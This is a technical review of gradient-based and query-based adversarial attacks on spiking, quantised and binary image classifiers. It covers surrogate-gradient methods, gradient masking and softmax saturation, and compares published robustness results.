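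Most of those surviving images were not robust, though some could be. With 20 steps of PGD instead of one step of FGSM, the same 19 backward passes left only 10.06% of the test images surviving. So at least 22.7% of the test images survived all 19 FGSM attacks but not PGD, because each FGSM attack took only one step.

Changing the algorithm doesn't remove the weaknesses the surrogates share. Sixteen of the 19 give a neuron a slope that depends only on its distance from the threshold, and they use the same width in every layer and at every time step. If a network needs a narrow surrogate in its early layers and a wide one in its later layers, all 16 may fail on the same image. Adding an attack that sets the width separately for each layer or neuron would probably help more than adding another triangular surrogate with a different width.

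## Can a surrogate gradient be fitted to each input and neuron?

Several attacks published since 2023 derive the missing slope from how spiking neurons behave, instead of using one fixed curve for the whole network. Researchers usually compare them with the basic attack, which backpropagates through every time step using the surrogate gradient used in training.

### Differentiating firing rates

In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023) first tested whether the timing of spikes matters. They randomly shuffled the order of each neuron's spikes but kept their number. The accuracy of a VGG-11 trained on spikes fell only from 93.06% to 92.21% on CIFAR-10, and a converted network lost no accuracy. Most of the information in these networks is therefore in how often each neuron fires.

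Rate gradient approximation (RGA) ignores individual spikes. It differentiates a neuron's firing rate $r_i$ with respect to its average input current $I_i$. With $w_{ij}$ as the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\;\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial I_i}\; w_{ij}.$$

Only the middle factor is unknown. To estimate it, Bu and colleagues consider a neuron that receives a constant current $I$. With leak factor $\lambda$ and threshold $\theta$, it fires once every $n$ steps, where

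$$n = \left\lceil \log_\lambda\!\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,\theta}{I}\right) \right\rceil .$$

For a current of 0.4, a leak factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 1, this gives one spike every three steps. The firing rate is still a step function of the current $I$, so they replace it with two straight lines. The first has a slope of 0.2 and covers currents up to $(1-\lambda)\theta$, which are too weak to make the neuron fire. The second is steeper, with a slope of about 0.52 in this example, and ends at twice the threshold, beyond which the slope is zero.

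RGA raised the success rate of one-step FGSM attacks at 8/255 on an undefended spiking ResNet-17 from 84.2% to 92.9%. With five-step PGD, both RGA and the basic attack exceeded 99.9%, so that test couldn't show which was stronger. Bu and colleagues also varied the leak, which Sharmin and colleagues had credited with making spiking networks more robust. At every leak factor from 0.5 to 1, RGA succeeded more often on the spiking network than FGSM did on a quantised ordinary network of the same layout.

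### Adding the timing back

RGA assumes that the average input determines the firing rate. Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, give a counterexample. Two neurons feed a third through weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and each fires in three of six time steps. The third has a threshold of 1, no leak and a soft reset. The order of the inputs doesn't change their average, but it does change how often the third neuron fires. It fires three times if positive and negative inputs alternate, starting with a positive one, four times if the positive inputs all come first, and twice if the negative inputs all come first.

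Their attack, HART, keeps a surrogate slope at each time step but removes the paths that carry errors from one time step back to the previous one. It then averages over time. With $s(t)$ for the neuron's spikes, $u(t)$ for its membrane potential and a triangular surrogate of width $w$, the error at a neuron is

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s(t)}\cdot\frac{\max\big(0,\; w - |u(t) - V_{th}|\big)}{w^2}.$$

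A wide triangle gives most neurons similar slopes, so the gradient is close to a rate gradient. A narrow one gives weight only to time steps when the neuron was near its threshold, so the gradient keeps more of the timing information. The attacker tries several widths and keeps the best. Since each layer receives the same error at every time step, the program can add up the slopes during the forward pass and then send one error back through the weights instead of one per time step.

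Hao and colleagues prove that HART's gradient equals a rate gradient on average, but only under strong assumptions, including a soft reset, uniformly distributed membrane potentials and surrogate slopes that add up to a particular value. Their three undefended CIFAR-10 VGG-11 networks have the same clean accuracies, to two decimal places, as Bu and colleagues' hard-reset networks, so they are probably the same networks. If so, the theorem doesn't cover them, because it assumes a soft reset.

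The experiments are better evidence for HART. On the VGG-11 without a leak, FGSM succeeded on 86.3% of images with the training surrogate, 90.4% with the same surrogate at its best width and 96.2% with HART. Tuning the width therefore accounts for about 4 of the 10 percentage points gained. On an adversarially trained VGG-11, ten-step PGD with five random restarts succeeded on 84.7% of images with the basic attack and 88.1% with HART.

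### Taking the width from the membrane potentials

Lun, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who has obtained a chip running a spiking network. The attacker knows the weights and the firing rule, but the chip doesn't store the surrogate from training. The attacker can still run the network and record its membrane potentials. Their potential-dependent surrogate is a bell curve whose width is the standard deviation σ of those potentials, which they calculate separately for each channel (a group of neurons that share weights):

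$$g(u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(u - V_{th} - 0.5\sigma)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Lun and colleagues derive the surrogate gradient by moving a neuron's potential up and down by a random amount and checking whether it crosses the threshold. If the potentials follow a normal distribution and the attack doesn't change that distribution, averaging over the random amounts gives a bell curve centred on the threshold. This holds only for potentials close to their mean, as they acknowledge, but the slopes matter most near the threshold. Most potentials lie below the threshold, so the curve would give too much weight to neurons that have not fired. They correct this by shifting the curve up by 0.5σ, an amount they chose by experiment.

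On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD at 8/255 succeeded on 28.2% of CIFAR-10 images with the basic attack, 46.5% with RGA, 59.6% with HART and 62.2% with the potential-dependent surrogate. But at 2/255, the potential-dependent surrogate succeeded on only 10.7%, while Square Attack, a black-box random search, succeeded on 44.8%. Clean accuracy was 90.65%, so the white-box attack alone would suggest a robust accuracy of 81%, but Square Attack shows that it is at most 50%.

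The white-box attack, PGD, missed many adversarial images that Square Attack found within the same budget, even though PGD used a surrogate fitted to the network's own potentials. Lun and colleagues attribute the poor white-box result to the network's adversarial training at 2/255, which may explain why PGD found so few adversarial images but not why Square Attack found many more.

### How much of a surrogate lies too close to the threshold?

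One standard deviation per channel still gives many neurons the same width. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang and colleagues instead fit the surrogate gradient's sharpness separately for each neuron, time step and image.

They start with a measure of how far a surrogate's slope has faded at a given distance from the threshold. Take a surrogate $g$ that is symmetric, never rises with distance from the threshold and has a total area of 1. For a neuron at distance $x \ge 0$, the gradient-vanishing degree is

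$$G(x) = \int_{-x}^{x} g(t)\,dt.$$

$G$ is the share of the surrogate's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does. It is usually 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far away. The true derivative of a step has all its area at the threshold, so its $G$ is 1 everywhere else.

Moving a little further out adds area at the rate $2g(x)$. Since $g$ never rises with distance, $G$ climbs more and more slowly, or at most at a constant rate, so it is concave. For a concave function, the average of its values is never more than its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). Write the surrogate as $\alpha k(\alpha x)$, where $\alpha$ is the sharpness, and let $G$ now belong to the basic shape $k$. If $X$ is the neuron's distance from its threshold over the course of the attack, then

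$$\mathbb{E}\big[G(\alpha X)\big] \;\le\; G\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[X]\big) \;\le\; A \qquad\text{whenever}\qquad \alpha \le \frac{G^{-1}(A)}{\mathbb{E}[X]}.$$

The attacker chooses the limit $A$ and uses the largest sharpness that the bound allows, because a sharper surrogate is closer to the real step. For the arctangent surrogate, $G(z) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(\frac{\pi}{2}z)$, and the rule becomes

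$$\alpha = \frac{2}{\pi\,\mathbb{E}[X]}\tan\!\left(\frac{\pi A}{2}\right).$$

With $A = 0.87$ and a mean distance of 0.5, the tangent is about 4.83 and the sharpness about 6.15. A neuron with a mean distance of 2 would get a sharpness of about 1.54, so its surrogate would be four times as wide.

The bound can be loose. A neuron that spends half the attack exactly at its threshold and half at distance 1 also has a mean distance of 0.5. With a sharpness of 6.15, its average vanishing degree is only about 0.47, so a sharper surrogate would also have met the limit of 0.87. The theorem also doesn't determine which limit gives the best attack. Wang and colleagues choose the limit by trial, usually searching between 0.82 and 0.90.

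### A running average for every neuron

The mean distance isn't known in advance, because each attack step changes the image and therefore the potentials. The adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG) estimates it as the attack proceeds. Let $d_k$ be a neuron's distance from its threshold at attack step $k$, for one image and one time step of the network. The method updates a running average $M$ of the distance and a running average $D$ of its fluctuations, then sets the sharpness:

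$$M_k = 0.9\,M_{k-1} + 0.1\,d_k$$

$$D_k = 0.9\,D_{k-1} + 0.1\,\big|d_k - M_k\big|$$

$$\alpha_k = \frac{G^{-1}(A)}{M_k + 1.5\,D_k}$$

$M$ starts at 1 and $D$ at 0. If the neuron's distance is 0.5 at the first step, $M$ becomes 0.95, $D$ becomes 0.045 and the sharpness is about 3.0. If the distance stays at 0.5, the sharpness gradually rises towards 6.15. The $D$ term keeps the surrogate somewhat wider for a neuron whose distance fluctuates.

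The term for fluctuations raises the attack's success rate. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded on 86.33% of images without the term, 88.44% with the standard weight of 1.5 on $D$, and 89.30% with a weight of 3.5. Success was still rising at the largest weight tested, so the standard weight does not give the strongest attack. Wang and colleagues leave explaining this trend to future work.

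### An optimiser for unreliable gradients

PGD moves every pixel value by the full step size, even if the sign of its gradient keeps flipping. Wang and colleagues designed Stable Adaptive PGD (SA-PGD) to make smaller moves in that case. With $g_k$ for the gradient at step $k$ and all operations applied to each pixel value separately, apart from the norms,

$$m_k = 0.5\,m_{k-1} + \frac{g_k}{\lVert g_k\rVert_1}, \qquad v_k = 0.8\,v_{k-1} + \frac{g_k^2}{\lVert g_k^2\rVert_1},$$

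$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\!\left(x_k + \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\eta_k\,\frac{m_k}{\sqrt{v_k}+\xi},\; -\eta_k,\; \eta_k\right)\right).$$

Here $m$ accumulates recent gradients, $v$ accumulates their squares, and ξ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The step size $\eta_k$ follows APGD's schedule. If a pixel value's gradient alternates in sign but stays the same size, its terms in $m$ partly cancel. Once the sums settle, that pixel value moves a third as far per step as one whose gradient has the same size and a constant sign, as long as neither reaches the clipping limit.

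The update resembles Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, with an added limit on each step. Wang and colleagues also tested a version without that limit, which did better than APGD with few steps but worse with many.

### Results on adversarially trained networks

The main tests used a 19-layer SEW-ResNet with direct coding and four time steps. Wang and colleagues trained it in four ways, each based on five-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives the percentage success rates of 100-step SA-PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. PDSG is the potential-dependent surrogate gradient.

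| Training | Clean accuracy | RGA | PDSG | Basic | HART | ASSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 78.69 | 65.08 | 68.76 | 75.11 | 79.49 | 88.44 |
| With SNN-RAT's weight constraint | 80.03 | 62.45 | 66.72 | 70.99 | 75.66 | 86.44 |
| With a sparse-gradient penalty | 77.93 | 52.65 | 55.43 | 60.37 | 67.71 | 77.00 |
| TRADES | 81.06 | 57.64 | 58.33 | 66.24 | 72.47 | 79.56 |

If these rates count only images that the network first classified correctly, replacing the basic attack with ASSG lowers robust accuracy from 19.6% to 9.1% for the first network and from 30.9% to 17.9% for the network with the sparse-gradient penalty. The basic attack therefore exaggerated the defences' robustness, but the four defences rank in the same order under both attacks.

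SA-PGD helped only when the surrogate gradient was good enough. On the first network, switching from APGD to SA-PGD raised ASSG's success rate from 84.06% to 88.44% but slightly lowered the basic attack's, from 75.38% to 75.11%.

The 13-point gap between the basic attack and ASSG does not all come from fitting the surrogate to each neuron. The basic attack used the triangle from training, while ASSG used an arctangent with a tuned limit $A$. Wang and colleagues also attacked the same network with one fixed sharpness for all neurons, tuned for each surrogate shape. These are the SA-PGD success rates in per cent:

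| Surrogate | Triangle | Arctangent |
|---|---|---|
| From training | 75.11 | not applicable |
| One tuned sharpness | 81.07 | 84.04 |
| ASSG | 89.53 | 88.44 |

A tuned arctangent with no adaptation gains 8.9 points over the basic attack, and adaptation adds another 4.4. But switching to the tuned arctangent changes the surrogate's shape as well as its sharpness. With a triangle throughout, tuning gains 6.0 points and adaptation adds another 8.5. Tuning also changes the triangle's height, because the triangle used in training has an area of 2 instead of 1. Adaptation makes the choice of shape less important. Across five shapes, attack success ranged from 77.90% to 84.04% with a tuned fixed sharpness and from 86.82% to 89.53% with ASSG.

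The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where the basic attack already succeeded on 88.26% of images. A tuned arctangent raised the success rate to 91.40%, and ASSG raised it to 93.19%. Depth may matter too. On CIFAR-10, ASSG led the basic attack by almost 20 points on a 43-layer network and by 13 on a 19-layer one, but on CIFAR-100 its lead was smaller on the deeper network.

### Parallel spiking neurons

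A parallel spiking neuron has no reset. It multiplies its inputs by a learned matrix to calculate its potentials for all time steps at once, and it has a separate learned threshold for each time step. The attacks that use firing rates don't fit this design, and Wang and colleagues did not run RGA on it.

HART did run, but against an adversarially trained network of such neurons it succeeded on only 43.43% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78.62% for the basic attack and 98.56% for ASSG. The network's clean accuracy is 77.37%, so an evaluator who relied on HART would report a robust accuracy of about 44%, while one who used ASSG would report about 1%. HART probably fails because it removes the paths between time steps, which in this network run through the learned matrix. ASSG needs only each potential's distance from its threshold, so the same code works on both kinds of neuron.

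Adversarial training may also have masked the network's gradient from the basic attack, since both used an arctangent surrogate with a sharpness of 4. Wang and colleagues don't report results for an attack with a fixed sharpness tuned to this network, so we can't tell how much of the last 20 points required adapting the surrogate to each input and neuron.

HART was also weak on integrate-and-fire neurons, which have no leak. It succeeded on 65.22% of images, compared with 76.54% for the basic attack and 90.47% for ASSG. Hao and colleagues had found HART clearly stronger than the basic attack on undefended networks without a leak, so HART isn't better on every network.

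HART slightly outperformed ASSG under Poisson coding, with 63.60% against 62.84% on CIFAR-10 and 81.15% against 81.01% on CIFAR-100. These attacks ran for 50 steps and averaged the gradient over ten random spike trains at each step. ASSG may have been weakened by its settings for Poisson coding, where Wang and colleagues gave the old running average a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.9. With one update per attack step, the arbitrary starting value of 1 would still have a weight of $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, in the final average. A longer attack or a better starting value might reverse the order.

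### Why do the papers disagree?

RGA and the potential-dependent surrogate did worse than the basic attack in every test that Wang and colleagues report, although the papers that introduced the two methods found them better in most cases. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to earlier comparisons using only ten-step PGD, which they say may favour a method that raises the loss quickly and then stalls. Their loss curves show that this can happen, since HART and the basic attack reached a higher loss than ASSG in the early steps but a lower one later.

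This is probably only part of the explanation. Lun and colleagues also ran APGD on their adversarially trained network. The attack with the potential-dependent surrogate still succeeded on 71.9% of images, compared with 41.4% for the basic attack. Hao and colleagues had already found RGA weaker than the basic attack on an adversarially trained network after only ten steps of PGD (74.4% against 78.6%).

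The basic attack differs between the papers because it depends on how the network was trained. On a ResNet-18 that Lun and colleagues trained with a rectangular surrogate, FGSM succeeded on 52.4% of images with that rectangle, 68.6% with an arctangent and 79.6% with the potential-dependent surrogate. Switching to an arctangent therefore closes more than half of the gap between the basic attack and the new surrogate. The two groups also used different budgets for adversarial training, 2/255 for Lun and colleagues and 8/255 for Wang and colleagues. Running all the attacks on both groups' networks, at both 10 and 100 steps, would show which differences matter.

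Tuning may have favoured ASSG as well. Wang and colleagues report its results at the best limit $A$ for each network, but they ran RGA and the potential-dependent surrogate with the settings from the original papers. An attacker is free to tune, so the ASSG results are valid evidence that the networks are vulnerable, but they are weaker evidence that the other methods are worse by the margins in the table.

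### What nobody has tested yet

Wang and colleagues do not compare ASSG with the 19-attack ensemble of Özdenizci and Legenstein, but ASSG takes less computation. On one graphics processor, 100 steps of SA-PGD on 256 CIFAR-10 images took 15.4 seconds and 13.6 gigabytes of memory with ASSG, compared with 11.3 seconds and 9.5 gigabytes with the basic attack. Nineteen runs of the basic attack would take up to about 215 seconds. Tuning $A$ adds several runs to ASSG's total.

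But the ensemble could still break images that ASSG misses. HART and the basic attack may also break some of these images, and pooling the existing runs would show how many. Wang and colleagues have released their code, which makes it easier to add ASSG to the ensemble.

Even ASSG with SA-PGD hadn't fully converged after 1,000 steps. Its success rate was still rising slowly, and the loss was only beginning to level off. The 88.44% success rate after 100 steps is therefore a lower bound on what the attack can achieve with more computation. Most adversarial training of spiking networks uses 5 to 10 steps of PGD with the training surrogate, so these networks are trained to resist a much weaker attack than ASSG with SA-PGD.

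ASSG would also be a useful test of defences that move neurons away from their thresholds, because an attack with a fixed narrow surrogate can stall on them. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Wang and colleagues reduced the number of neurons near the threshold by 40%. ASSG would widen the surrogate for such a network, so robustness against ASSG would be more convincing than robustness against a fixed narrow surrogate.

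No one seems to have published a reply to ASSG or an independent test of it yet. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), a defence paper from October, still lists FGSM, PGD and their variants as the most common attacks on spiking networks.

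## Do quantised and binary networks resist attack, or only hide their gradients?

Quantised and binary networks raise the same doubt as spiking ones, but they have no time steps or membrane potentials, so it is easier to work out why an attack on them failed. Four features matter, and they call for different responses from the attacker:

- Rounded activations put a staircase between the image and the loss, so the true derivative is zero almost everywhere. Attackers usually get past it with the straight-through estimator.
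- Rounded weights leave the derivative intact, so the attacker needs no substitute for it.
- Random rounding means that the attacker faces a slightly different network at every step. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over the random draws.
- Large output scores can saturate the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. The gradient then almost disappears before it reaches the network's layers. Binary weights make this more likely because they are +1 or −1 instead of small fractions. The attacker has to shrink the scores.

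### How large scores saturate the softmax

Let $z_k$ be the network's score for class $k$, and let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The softmax probabilities and the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss are

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k .$$

Backpropagation starts from these derivatives. With two classes, they depend only on the gap between the correct score and the wrong one:

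| Score gap | Probability of correct class | Derivative for correct score | Derivative for wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | −0.000000002 | 0.000000002 |

Increasing the gap between the correct and wrong scores from 5 to 20 shrinks the gradient by a factor of about three million. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so in exact arithmetic this wouldn't affect them. But at a gap of 20, the correct class's probability is about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. The derivative for the correct score then becomes exactly zero, and the attack raises the wrong score without trying to lower the correct one. Above a gap of about 104, the wrong class's probability also becomes zero, and the gradient vanishes completely. A binary network could easily reach such a gap, because an output unit that adds up 1,000 inputs of ±1 with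 weights of ±1 can score anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000.

### Binary networks on handwritten digits

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, compared binary and full-precision networks on MNIST. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, their largest binary network kept 78% accuracy and the full-precision network kept 17%. Another binary network, trained with a small learned factor that scaled down its hidden-layer outputs, kept only 16%, so the advantage disappeared once those outputs were of ordinary size.

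They suspected two kinds of gradient masking. One was saturation, since the binary network's output scores were about four times larger than those of the other two versions. The other came from the network's discontinuous derivatives, which they thought would be harder for an attacker to overcome.

Attacks from a substitute network, with the same budget of 0.3, reversed the ranking, leaving the plain binary network with 39% accuracy and the full-precision network with 73%. The binary network had therefore looked more robust only because FGSM could not use its gradient.

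Galloway and colleagues also rounded the weights of one layer at random each time the network ran. They tested this with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. After 100 steps, the randomly rounded network kept 71% accuracy, compared with 1.8% for the best full-precision network. After 1,000 steps, its accuracy fell to 38%. But the attack used only one random draw per step, and EOT later defeated a similar defence, stochastic activation pruning, by averaging over ten draws per step. Nobody seems to have tested randomly rounded weights this way, so the 71% is weak evidence of robustness.

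### Rescaling the scores

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, remove the saturation by multiplying all the scores by one positive number $\beta$ before computing the loss. The largest score stays the largest, so any image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original. The gradient with respect to the image becomes

$$\nabla_x L(\beta) = \beta\, J^{\top}\big(p(\beta) - y\big),$$

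where $J$ contains the derivative of every score with respect to every pixel value. A very large $\beta$ saturates the softmax and makes the bracket zero. A $\beta$ near zero makes the whole product zero.

They propose two rules for choosing $\beta$. The simpler rule sets $\beta$ to 1 divided by the average singular value of $J$, so that a small change to the image keeps its size, on average, when it reaches the scores. The rule also keeps the probability of the correct class below 0.99. With ten classes, any $\beta$ below $6.79/\gamma$ ensures this, where $\gamma$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. For a gap of 40, that limit is about 0.17.

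Their alternative rule sets $\beta$ separately for each image, to the value at which the gradient changes fastest as the image changes. They measure this by the size of the matrix of second derivatives. For a two-class ReLU network, the best $\beta$ makes the rescaled score gap about 2.4, which gives the correct class a probability of about 92%.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The last column uses the simpler rule.

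| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.01 |

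Accuracy on the last network was 78% under plain PGD and almost zero under rescaled PGD. Rescaling changes only the scores, not the substitute derivative inside the network, so nearly all of the apparent robustness came from saturation. The straight-through estimator, although crude, was enough to break this network once the scores were smaller.

A loss that does not saturate can have much the same effect as rescaling. Croce and Hein's test suite includes a loss that divides one difference between scores by another, so the overall size of the scores cancels out. PGD with this loss reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with binary weights from 26.98% to zero. When the activations were binary too, accuracy was 4.57% under PGD with this loss and 0.03% under rescaled PGD.

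The scale has to suit the network. Fixing $\beta$ at 0.1 weakened PGD on an adversarially trained full-precision network, raising measured accuracy from 48.73% to 61.27%. That network's scores were probably small already, and shrinking them further would make the attack push towards all the wrong classes at once.

### Rounding activations or only weights

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at 1 to 4 bits, with either the weights alone rounded or the activations as well. They used five attacks:

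- FGSM and the basic iterative method (PGD without a random start) follow the gradient, with the straight-through estimator where needed.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack does the same but looks for the smallest successful change.
- SPSA estimates the gradient by changing all the pixels at once in random directions.
- ZOO estimates it by nudging one pixel value at a time. Like Carlini-Wagner, it looks for a small change and has no fixed budget.

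The other three had a budget of about 0.03. Accuracy under attack, in per cent, was:

| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights only | 1-bit weights and activations | 2-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12 | 11 | 66 | 19 | 18 |
| Basic iterative | 7 | 7 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| SPSA | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| ZOO | 0 | 0 | 56 | 83 | 73 |

The last two columns are for networks with both weights and activations rounded. Rounding only the weights made almost no difference to any attack. Rounding the activations made ZOO fail at every bit width tested, because nudging one pixel value either leaves every activation on the same step, so the estimated derivative is zero, or moves one to the next step, so the estimate is huge. The basic iterative method failed only on the fully binary network, where SPSA did far better. An attack that uses no gradient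 should not beat one that does, so Bernhard and colleagues concluded that the gradient was masked.

Bernhard and colleagues' result for binary weights seems to contradict that of Gupta and Ajanthan, who found strong gradient masking in such networks. The output layer probably explains the difference. Gupta and Ajanthan rounded every layer, but Bernhard and colleagues never rounded the output layer, so it could keep the scores at an ordinary size. On ImageNet, Gupta and Ajanthan tested binary networks with full-precision first and last layers and extra scaling factors. These networks had no masking, and ordinary PGD broke them completely.

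### Networks with 8 bits

Engineers more often use 8 bits than one, because 8-bit networks lose very little clean accuracy. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested 8-bit networks that read electroencephalography (EEG) signals, the brain's electrical activity recorded from the scalp, to recognise which of four movements a person is imagining. They attacked the networks through a simulation of 8-bit rounding that lets gradients pass, using 20 steps of PGD with five restarts and a budget of 0.005 on the standardised signal. The results for a small network called EEGNet, in per cent, were:

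| Network | Clean accuracy | Direct attack | Attack made on the full-precision network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 57.39 | 22.83 | not applicable |
| 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.42 | 22.57 | 22.78 |
| 8-bit, fine-tuned with rounding | 57.45 | 22.52 | 22.70 |

The attack made on the full-precision network did very slightly worse against the 8-bit network than the direct attack did. It should have done better if 8-bit rounding had hidden the gradient. The gradients of the two networks also pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical directions. Both comparisons rely on gradient attacks, so they can't rule out masking that the full-precision network shares, but they are good evidence that rounding added none.

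The simulation also matched real hardware fairly well. On a small Nvidia computer, the first 8-bit version of EEGNet gave the same answer as the simulation for 97.84% of attacked inputs, although some of its layers still ran at 32 bits.

A high cosine similarity between gradients partly reflects shared weights. Rehman and Shafique made their 8-bit networks from the full-precision one, whereas Bernhard and colleagues trained each network separately and found that gradients were nearly perpendicular between bit widths and attacks transferred poorly. A lower similarity also doesn't mean more robustness. When Rehman and Shafique removed half of EEGNet's weights, the cosine similarity fell to 0.921, but accuracy under direct attack was 23.60%, less than a percentage point above the full-precision network's.

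Attacks that can only query the network can be much less effective at 8 bits. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested networks for microcontrollers, the cheap chips inside household devices and sensors. On CIFAR-10, the random-search Square Attack left a full-precision network with 6.1% accuracy, its 16-bit version with 16.4% and its 8-bit version with 82.3%. ZOO did not change the 8-bit network's accuracy. When they ran Square Attack on the full-precision network and fed the resulting images to the 8-bit one, accuracy fell to 29.9%, so the direct attack had missed many images that fool the 8-bit network.

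Costa and Pinto also estimated gradients by making small changes to the input, and counted how many estimates were zero. The share of zeros rose from 70% at full precision to 73% at 16 bits and 88% at 8 bits. Input rounding may be part of the cause, since it would erase a small enough change before the first layer, as in Goodfellow's staircase construction. At 8 bits, the output probabilities also have only 256 levels, so a query attack often can't detect whether a change has helped.

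Even so, they concluded that 8-bit networks are generally more robust, partly because attacks that use only the predicted label needed larger changes to fool them. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark and found no such advantage. They sent 50,000 images to an 8-bit network, trained a full-precision substitute on the labels it returned, and ran PGD on the substitute at 8/255. The resulting images cut the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The same procedure cut a full-precision network's from 84.8% to 40.2%.

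Huckelberry and colleagues say their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware, but it did about equally well on both networks, which suggests otherwise. The review *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) states that transferred attacks often succeed more against quantised networks than against full-precision ones, but the small difference here is within sampling error for 1,000 images. Huckelberry and colleagues' comparison with Square Attack is also uneven, because they list a maximum pixel change of 0.01 for Square Attack and 0.03 for their own attack.

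The bit width at which masking begins therefore depends on the attack. Attacks that estimate derivatives from small changes to the input can fail at 8 bits and, to some extent, at 16. In Bernhard and colleagues' tests, the basic iterative method with the straight-through estimator worked at 2 bits but failed on the fully binary network. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the same estimator but has no fixed perturbation budget, still cut that network's accuracy to 11%. Saturation depends on the size of the scores, so a binary network with suitable scaling can avoid it.

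### Does rounding absorb a perturbation or amplify it?

Rounding could also change a network's true robustness. Rounding to the nearest 0.25 removes the difference between 0.50 and 0.60 but increases the difference between 0.62 and 0.63 from 0.01 to 0.25.

Lin, Gan and Han measured the relative disturbance from an attack after the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network in *Defensive Quantization* (2019). Rounding activations to 3 bits reduced the disturbance when the attack budget was below about 3/255 and increased it for larger budgets. The problem gets worse in deeper layers, because an ordinary network amplifies the disturbance from layer to layer.

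Their defence limits the amplification. It adds a penalty to the training loss $L_{CE}$ that pushes each layer's weight matrix $W_l$ towards leaving the size of its input unchanged:

$$L = L_{CE} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \big\lVert W_l^{\top} W_l - I \big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Under FGSM at 8/255, ordinary networks with activations of 1 to 5 bits kept between 8.5% and 30.2% accuracy, compared with 39.3% at full precision. With the penalty, all the quantised networks kept about 50%, slightly more than the 49.1% of a full-precision network trained the same way.

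These FGSM results are a poor measure of true robustness. Under PGD at 8/255, the ordinary full-precision network kept 1% accuracy, and a network with the defence and 1-bit activations kept 4%. Much of the difference under FGSM therefore comes from how well a single gradient step works on each network. Bernhard and colleagues had also criticised the study's reliance on FGSM.

The defence looks more useful when combined with adversarial training, where it raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 44% to 50%. Lin and colleagues do not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rounding in that test. Adversarial images made on a substitute network were no more effective than the white-box attack, which is evidence against severe masking, but mild masking could still account for some of the gain. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021)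 later used the same idea to limit the amplification of errors that rounding introduces into the weights.

They also re-tested a defence that combined adversarial training with activations rounded to 2 bits after a tanh, a smooth function that flattens out for large inputs. Its accuracy under white-box PGD was 71.0%, compared with 50.5% for a full-precision network. On adversarial images made using another network, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 65.6% for the full-precision network. White-box accuracy was only 48.9% when a clipped ReLU replaced the tanh, so the flat parts of the tanh had probably masked the gradient.

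### What remains after adversarial training

A comparison between bit widths is fair only if the networks have some robustness that quantisation could reduce. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) trained the same small ResNet in several ways and rounded both its weights and activations. The figures are percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255.

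| Training | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, then rounded | 47.84 | 47.74 | 46.58 | 46.43 |
| Adversarial, with rounding throughout | 45.83 | 46.48 | 46.79 | 46.83 |

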